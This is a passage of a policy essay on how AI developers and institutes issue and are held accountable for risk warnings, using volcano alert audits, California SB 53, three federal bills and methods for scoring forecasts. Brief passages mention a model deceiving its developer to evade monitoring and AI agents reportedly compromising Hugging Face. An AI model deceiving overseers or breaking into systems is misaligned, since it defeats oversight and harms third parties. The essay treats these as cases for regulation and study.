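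L'Aquila also showed that when scientists speak only to officials, nobody outside the room can tell if an official misreports them. The families could reasonably ask why six experts had left the claim of "no danger" uncorrected for six days. The division of roles works only if scientists publish their estimates under their own names and have a duty to correct an official who misstates them.

### When one company does everything

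In AI, the same developer often runs the capability evaluations, judges whether a model is over a threshold, tells the public how safe it is and earns money from its release, whereas De Bernardinis had no product to sell. Developers don't always lean towards reassurance, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards when they only suspected that a model had crossed a threshold. But when a company finds nothing to worry about, outsiders have few ways to check.

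Employees could check safety claims, at some risk to themselves. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported in October that OpenAI had fired three people, one of whom believed it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The same week, they quoted an essay by David Robinson, who had resigned from the company's safety team. He described his former colleagues as careful, but said the company rushed from launch to launch without taking enough care. These are one side's accounts, and they don't show that any particular safety claim was false.

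California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law to address this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting developers, who have most of the expertise, to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with revenue above $500 million a year have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it.

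The clause closest to the L'Aquila case forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed a theory as weak as the discharge of energy might meet the good-faith condition but not the reasonableness one. The penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company in that group. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

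Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency services office within 15 days. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But three of the four kinds of incident require harm that has already occurred, such as a death or an injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

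LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a company that learns of a specific and substantial danger to the public doesn't have to report it to the emergency services office. Large developers do, though, send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries, like the incident reports, are exempt from the state's public records law, so a hospital deciding whether to disconnect its systems would learn nothing from them directly.

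OpenAI's agents' compromise of Hugging Face showed how narrow SB 53's definitions are. They exclude a break-in that injures nobody unless the damage is enormous or the model was deceiving its developer. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Scott Wiener, the senator behind the law, called its failure to cover the incident a mistake.

Whistleblower rules fill part of the gap. Any employee who reasonably believes that a company has broken SB 53, for instance by making a misleading statement about risk, can report it to the authorities with legal protection against retaliation. For dangers that break no law, the protection covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents, and it is unclear how many people that is. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces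 the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The rules exclude contractors, who do much of the safety testing, and outside evaluation firms. LawAI notes that the state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, though a dismissed employee can sue for damages.

California is already considering going further. On 18 September, two years after vetoing a tougher bill, the governor ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He told them to study measures including mandatory independent checks, auditors inside companies and broader incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On 18 November the state released its next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

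### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would take some of these roles away from the developer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Who decides about release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The developer, but the government could block a dangerous model |
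| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval a developer would need first |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The developer, if the model meets government standards, but the Commerce Secretary could block it |

MONITOR would most change who decides on releases, since a model could not be released until the government approved it. SAFE AI would most change who tests models. Its evaluators would test them before a company used them, even internally, which would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face better than a check before public release. FRONTIER would leave developers the most freedom, with no binding federal safety standards.

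The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends the private verifiers in an earlier version of FRONTIER, arguing that adequate tests don't exist yet and somebody has to develop them quickly. It concedes that nobody can say when a model has had enough testing to be called safe. Independent testers can therefore remove a conflict of interest but not the uncertainty, so they too will need a way of saying "we don't know" that nobody can present as "no danger". A verifier that developers choose and pay may also have reasons to please them. This will matter soon, because Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

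SAFE AI also goes furthest on liability, as it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Lori Trahan, the sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, has put forward a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of SAFE AI's three sponsors, argued in a press release that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). SAFE AI's main weakness is that, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

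Developers have also tried to shape the rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, calling it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. A developer's technical knowledge is useful in drafting a law, but a company that already measures the hazard and announces the result should not have much say over who checks that result.

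### Candid or defensive

Liability could make companies warn more or less, depending on what they have to pay for. After the 2012 convictions, many scientists feared that experts would refuse to advise governments or would warn about everything. Something like the second may have happened in January 2013, when thousands of people in Tuscany's Garfagnana valley spent a night outdoors after officials passed on a warning of possible further tremors. No large earthquake came. Some commentators blamed the verdict, but one night is weak evidence, and a moderate earthquake there a few days earlier had given officials good reason to be cautious.

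Hindsight makes the problem worse. Suppose a hundred developers each correctly estimate a 2% chance that their models will cause serious harm. About two of them will cause it, and a court will hear only about those. If the court treats the low estimate as proof of negligence, the others will start saying 20%. Their customers will then be unable to tell a 2% risk from a 20% one, just as readers can't when a developer says "we cannot rule it out".

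Liability can also discourage a company from testing its models, because a plaintiff can use a worrying result as evidence and a company that never ran the test has no result to hand over. Compulsory testing by outsiders would stop companies from avoiding tests, which is one reason to combine liability with the kind of evaluation SAFE AI proposes. California has taken a softer approach in another law, SB 813, which sets up voluntary audits. According to Moses, such an audit would be relevant in a later lawsuit but would not settle it, so a developer gets some credit for being audited but no immunity.

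If developers must pay for the harm itself, whatever they said beforehand, they gain less from reassuring the public and more from preventing the harm. This works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. SB 53's test of good faith and reasonableness seems about right for judging the statements, provided that courts apply it to the evidence available when the statement was made. A developer that had published "about 2% this year, and we cannot say when" would then have a good defence even if the harm came the following week, while one that had said "no danger" on the same evidence would not.

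## Checking whether a warning system is reliable

Nobody can tell from one year whether a developer was right to say "about 2% this year", because a 2% chance is consistent with both a disaster and a quiet year. People can judge such estimates from a long record of warnings, provided that someone scores predictions of whether an event will happen separately from predictions of when. With a single grade, an institute that warns of events that never happen would score the same as one that warns of the right events but gets the dates wrong.

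Suppose an institute has issued ten warnings, each with a p and an F. The last column shows the value of F on the day the event happened. A value of 0.30 means the institute had given the event a 30% chance of happening by that day, if it happened at all.

| Warning | p | Outcome | Share of F that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Event | 0.30 |
| 2 | 90% | Event | 0.55 |
| 3 | 90% | Event | 0.70 |
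| 4 | 90% | Event | 0.93 |
| 5 | 90% | No event | – |
| 6 | 60% | Event | 0.85 |
| 7 | 60% | Event | 0.97 |
| 8 | 60% | No event | – |
| 9 | 60% | No event | – |
| 10 | 60% | Still open | 0.60 so far |

Two more events came without any warning.

### Scoring whether

Warning 10 can't be scored until its time limit passes. Of the other nine, six were hits and three were false alarms, so two-thirds of the finished warnings came true. Two more events happened without a warning, which means warnings preceded six of the eight events. Readers need both figures because an institute could avoid missing any events by warning about everything, or keep false alarms low by warning only of the obvious.

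These counts treat a 60% warning like a 90% one. The *Brier score* takes account of the difference:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

Each warning's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened by the time limit and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is therefore 0. A hit at 90% adds 0.01 to the total, while a false alarm at 90% adds 0.81. The nine warnings total 1.89, an average of 0.21. Someone who gave all nine the same probability of 67% would have averaged 0.22, so the institute did only slightly better than a forecaster who made no distinction between likely and unlikely events.

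*Calibration* compares the stated probabilities with what happened. Four of the five events given a 90% probability happened, as did two of the four resolved events given 60%. Both shares are a little low, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see at least one of five 90% events fail to happen about 41% of the time. Calibration alone is also not enough, because a forecaster who said 67% every time would be perfectly calibrated on this record, but nobody could tell from those warnings which event to prepare for first.

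None of this counts the two missed events against the institute, because it had published no probability for either. To include them in the Brier score, the institute would have to publish forecasts in quiet periods too.

Forecasters should also score the outcomes they thought improbable. Wright and colleagues report that some outcomes they had thought unlikely happened at Sinabung, including the collapse of the entire lava dome in January 2014. If a team gives each of 20 outcomes a 5% chance, one should happen on average, and the team needs the full list to tell whether too many did.

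### Scoring when

The simplest test of F is to count how often the event fell inside the stated interval. An 80% interval that leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of F runs from 0.10 to 0.90 in the last column. Four of the six events fell inside it. Even if the intervals were correct, four or fewer events would fall inside about a third of the time.

The positions are more informative. *IAVCEI Testing*, a presentation on testing eruption forecasts, explains that they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are right. Here they average 0.72 rather than 0.5, and both events outside the interval were late. If the forecasts were right, an average this far from 0.5 would occur by chance about one time in 15, so the institute may well be expecting events too soon.

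The three false alarms are no help in judging F, which describes only events that come before the limit. Warning 10 does help a little. If its event comes, it will come in the last 40% of the distribution. Statisticians call such a case *censored*, and the presentation recommends including it with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method from survival analysis. In effect, the method shares the open case out equally among the four events at later positions, so that each counts as 1.25. The share inside the interval becomes 4.5 of 7, or 64% instead of 67%. (The method assumes that the event will come eventually. By the updating rule given earlier, the chance of that has fallen from 60% to 38%, so the open case should strictly count as about 0.4 of a case, which makes the share 66%.)

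One open case hardly matters, but most cases in a young record may still be open. Suppose the institute issues 20 warnings on the same day and forecasts that each event will happen in about two years. After one year, only the five earliest events have happened. Grading only those five would suggest that the institute forecasts events too late, even if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

An institute could also score well by making its intervals very wide, so it should report their width next to the score. Reporting the average date instead is not enough, because very different forecasts can have the same average. *IAVCEI Testing* gives the example of a forecast that a volcano "will either erupt this year, or in 100 years time", which can have the same mean as a forecast of an eruption in about 50 years.

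### How little a short record proves

If 10 of an institute's 20 warnings come true, the estimated success rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 73%. That record is too short to show whether the institute's warnings are usually right or usually wrong.

With 100 events after 200 warnings, the interval would narrow to between 43% and 57%. Collecting 200 warnings would take almost 17 years at one a month. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the warnings are independent, and warnings about the same capability in successive models are not.

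### Two audits of volcano alerts

Volcanologists have enough alerts and eruptions on record to check how reliable their warnings are. A worldwide audit published in 2014 compared alert levels with 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013. The alert never rose in 39% of the eruptions, and in another 39% the observatory raised it only after the eruption had begun. A raised alert was in place beforehand in just 19%. The auditors called the alert "timely" in only 5%, where it had climbed step by step to a suitably high level before the eruption.

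Better instruments seemed to help. The figure was 43%, instead of 19%, at volcanoes with a good network (typically three or four nearby seismometers plus ground-movement and gas measurements), and 14% at volcanoes with one or two seismometers.

Cameron and colleagues adapted the auditors' categories to 53 eruptions in Alaska between 1989 and 2017. They counted an eruption as forecast if the Alaska Volcano Observatory had issued a written warning before it began:

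| Eruptions | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Monitored volcano, quiet for more than 15 years, magmatic eruption | 4 of 4 |
| Monitored volcano, quiet for more than 15 years, steam-driven eruption | 0 of 1 |
| Monitored volcano, quiet for less than 15 years | 3 of 16 |
| No working local seismic network | 2 of 32 |
| All | 9 of 53 |

The overall rate of 17% describes very few of these volcanoes well. At a volcano that has been quiet for decades, rising magma usually has to break rock, and seismometers detect the resulting earthquakes. Pavlof has a hot, open passage through which magma can rise with little warning. It has erupted seven times since the observatory opened, and the observatory did not forecast the start of any of those eruptions. An AI institute should likewise break down its record by type of hazard, because success with cyber warnings may not be evidence that its biology warnings are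 reliable.

Four successes in four cases are consistent with any true success rate above about 40%. The perfect record also depends on leaving out Kanaga, where a small steam-driven eruption came without warning in 2012. Leaving it out is reasonable for a study of magma, but steam-driven eruptions can also be deadly, as when one killed hikers on Ontake.

The most useful part of the Alaskan audit may be its list of events, which gives the date of each eruption and of the observatory's notice. Cameron and colleagues set no limit on how early a warning could come, but a stricter reader can use these dates to apply one. If a forecast has to come no more than 30 days before the eruption, Shishaldin in 1999, with 58 days' notice, and Redoubt in 2009, with 130, no longer count as successes. The total falls from nine to seven, and four out of four becomes three out of four.

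### When an alert cannot be wrong

In the worldwide audit, no eruption followed 33% of the alerts. The auditors counted these alerts as appropriate rather than as false alarms, reasoning that the volcanoes had been restless and that an observatory is right to raise its alert when magma rises and lower it when the magma stalls. This put the success rate for alerts at 55%. The published shares imply about 178 alerts, of which about 59 were followed by no eruption. Counting those 59 as failures would lower the success rate to 21%.

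Cameron and colleagues similarly count only a rise to Red as a possible false alarm, since the lower colours may simply indicate unrest. They found one false alarm, at Spurr in late 1992, when the observatory twice announced that a large eruption was likely within 24 to 48 hours and none came. Of the observatory's 31 first moves from Green to Yellow at monitored volcanoes, six came before an eruption and eight came after one had begun. The other 17 were followed by no confirmed eruption.

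This leniency makes sense because an alert that says only that a volcano is restless isn't false if no eruption follows, and penalizing observatories for such alerts would teach them to wait. But the same rule could make a poor system look reliable. An observatory that raised its alert at every tremor and never lowered it would have no missed events and, by this definition, no false alarms. Cameron and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem at Cleveland, a remote volcano that often stays at Yellow or Orange for months or years. Its eruptions at raised levels could have looked like many successful forecasts, so they merged 12 eruptions between 2005 and 2017 into one, which they did not count as forecast.

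The leniency also affects the worldwide auditors' advice. They urged observatories to raise alerts more freely, because about 150 alerts had been missing or late and only five premature. But they counted an alert as premature only if an observatory lowered it too soon before an eruption. Adding the 59 alerts with no eruption makes the comparison about 150 to 64. That may still justify more alerts, but the answer now depends on how much harm an unnecessary alert does.

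Japan's scale allows a stricter test, because the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) raises a volcano to Level 2 or above only when it judges that an eruption may be imminent. Takagi and Yamasato, in *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities by the Japan Meteorological Agency*, counted 14 hits, 45 warnings with no eruption and 10 missed eruptions between December 2007 and March 2025. They used the *threat score*, which weather forecasters also use:

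threat score = hits / (hits + false alarms + missed events) = 14/69 ≈ 0.20

If the 45 warnings with no eruption counted as appropriate, 59 of the 69 cases would be successes, or 86%.

Takagi and Yamasato's 0.20 measures something different from the worldwide 19%, although they call the two figures consistent. The 19% is a share of eruptions, and the comparable Japanese figure is 14 of 24, or 58%. Japan therefore seems to have warned of a far larger share of its eruptions, though differences in how the two studies chose their cases could explain part of the gap.

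A warning system's measured reliability depends on whether we count warnings or days under warning. Asama, in central Japan, has one of the better threat scores per warning, at 0.40. But Takagi (2025), in *Issue of volcanic warning, eruption occurrence and volcanic activity evaluation in Japan*, reported that it erupted on only 16 of its 2,945 days under warning. Sakurajima erupted on 3,761 of 6,281 such days. Sakurajima has been active for so long that its warning has never ended, so counting by days gives the highest score where a new warning is least needed.

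### Warnings that prevent what they forecast

When an AI institute warns of a harm that doesn't happen, it also has the excuse that the response to the warning may have prevented it. (A warning can also make harm more likely, for instance by drawing attackers' attention to a flaw.) If every warning that isn't followed by harm counts as a success, nobody can judge how reliable the institute's warnings are.

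One remedy is to publish two probabilities, with and without the recommended response. Suppose an institute issues ten warnings, each giving the event a 50% chance if nobody acts and a 25% chance if developers add certain safeguards. If the developers add them and three events follow, that is close to the 2.5 the institute forecast. A reader who knew only about the 50% would have expected five and might think the institute had exaggerated. If no events followed, the institute could not simply take the credit, because by its own forecasts that result had only a 6% chance even with the safeguards. It would suggest that the danger was smaller than the institute said or that the safeguards worked better.

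This tests the 25% but not the 50%, which applies to circumstances that did not occur. Sometimes there is partial evidence about those circumstances. After a warning about a software flaw, for example, some organisations fix the flaw and others do not, so an institute can compare break-ins in the two groups. The comparison is imperfect because organisations that ignore warnings are probably careless in other ways too.

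It also helps to forecast some events that the response will not prevent, such as the release of an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy. Forecasting that release is therefore a fairly clean test of an institute's judgement about capabilities.

### Moving thresholds, new tests and rare events

Asama erupted twice in August 2019 without a warning, because the usual signs had not appeared. Takagi and Yamasato recount that a closer look at the records showed one type of shallow earthquake had become rarer and another more common, perhaps because something was blocking the volcano's vent. By trial and error, they found thresholds that would have triggered a warning 75 hours before the first eruption, and the JMA updated its criteria in 2024. A similar change in September 2019 was not followed by an eruption, but it would not have met the new criteria.

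That was a sensible repair. But a rule fitted to three cases will get those three right, so the 2019 eruptions must still count as missed events, and the new rule has no track record yet. The same applied to an automatic forecaster that researchers ran in real time at Whakaari, an island volcano in New Zealand, for 18 months from February 2020. It raised three false alarms, all because of distant earthquakes. The researchers changed it to filter out such earthquakes, and the false alarms disappeared in a rerun. Only a new period of real-time testing could show whether the changed version is reliable.

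AI developers rewrite their thresholds too, as Anthropic did twice in 2026 with the one for automated research. A forecast made in March about that threshold should be scored against the March wording. If nobody can apply the old wording any more, the forecaster should mark the case void and publish the number of void cases. Otherwise, a developer could drop its failed forecasts from the record by rewriting the threshold.

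Replacing a test causes a similar problem. For example, a forecast that GPT-5's time horizon would reach three hours was wrong on METR's old tasks and right on its new ones. Forecasters can avoid disputes by naming the version of the test. Testers can also run the old and new versions on the same models for a while so that outsiders can convert scores between them.

The hardest problem is that severe harm is rare. If 20 developers each estimate a 2% risk of severe harm and none occurs, that is good evidence against a true risk of 20% each, which would produce no harm only about 1% of the time. But it is very poor evidence against a true risk of 4% each, because the chance of no harm is 44% at that level, compared with 67% at 2%. We could not tell from the record if all 20 had understated the risk by half.

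The Brier score also barely distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones when the risk is low. If the true risk is 2%, a developer who always says 2% will average 0.0196, and one who always says 0% will average 0.0200. A *logarithmic score* separates them better. It penalises a forecaster by −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A developer who always says 0% will have a perfect score until harm first occurs, and will then get an infinite penalty.

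Harm is so rare that institutes will also have to score forecasts of earlier steps, such as a model crossing a threshold or attackers gaining access, which happen often enough to grade within a few years. *IAVCEI Testing* notes that forecasts for different volcanoes can be combined in one test of timing, and institutes could pool forecasts from several developers in the same way. A good record on the early steps would make an institute's judgement of those steps more credible, but it would leave its forecasts of the damage step, the most uncertain one in the illustrative cyberattack tree, almost untested.

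### What to publish

The sample alert about Zero Energy already states the event, p, part of F and the outer time limit. For outsiders to grade a developer or institute over several years, it would have to publish a register of all its warnings, with some additions:

| Addition | What it lets outsiders do |
|---|---|
| The version of the threshold or test, and a named outside judge | Settle the outcome without arguing about definitions |
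| Dates by which 10%, 50% and 90% of F will have passed | Score the timing, including that of open cases |
| Probabilities with and without the recommended response | Grade warnings that people acted on |
| A dated log of what the developer and others did | Check which of those probabilities applies |
| Forecasts at fixed intervals, even when nothing seems wrong | Count missed events |
| Every past warning, including false, void and withdrawn ones | Recalculate the scores by stricter rules |

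Two volcano services already do much of this. The JMA publishes its criteria for each volcano, and Takagi and Yamasato's count includes warnings that were not followed by an eruption. Alaska's list lets anyone grade the observatory's warnings again. But both audits involved the services' own scientists, and neither service routinely gives the probabilities needed to calculate a Brier score.

No AI developer seems to publish such a register. OpenAI's two dated announcements about Astra came close, but they gave no probability. Ajeya Cotra, forecasting as an individual, did better. She published a median and a range for METR's time horizons and then graded them in public.

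Some warnings would help attackers if published immediately, such as one that describes an unrepaired flaw. A developer could file these under seal with a regulator on the day it makes them, and the regulator could publish them after the repair. Until then, the regulator should publish the number of sealed warnings, so that a developer cannot quietly keep the embarrassing ones sealed.
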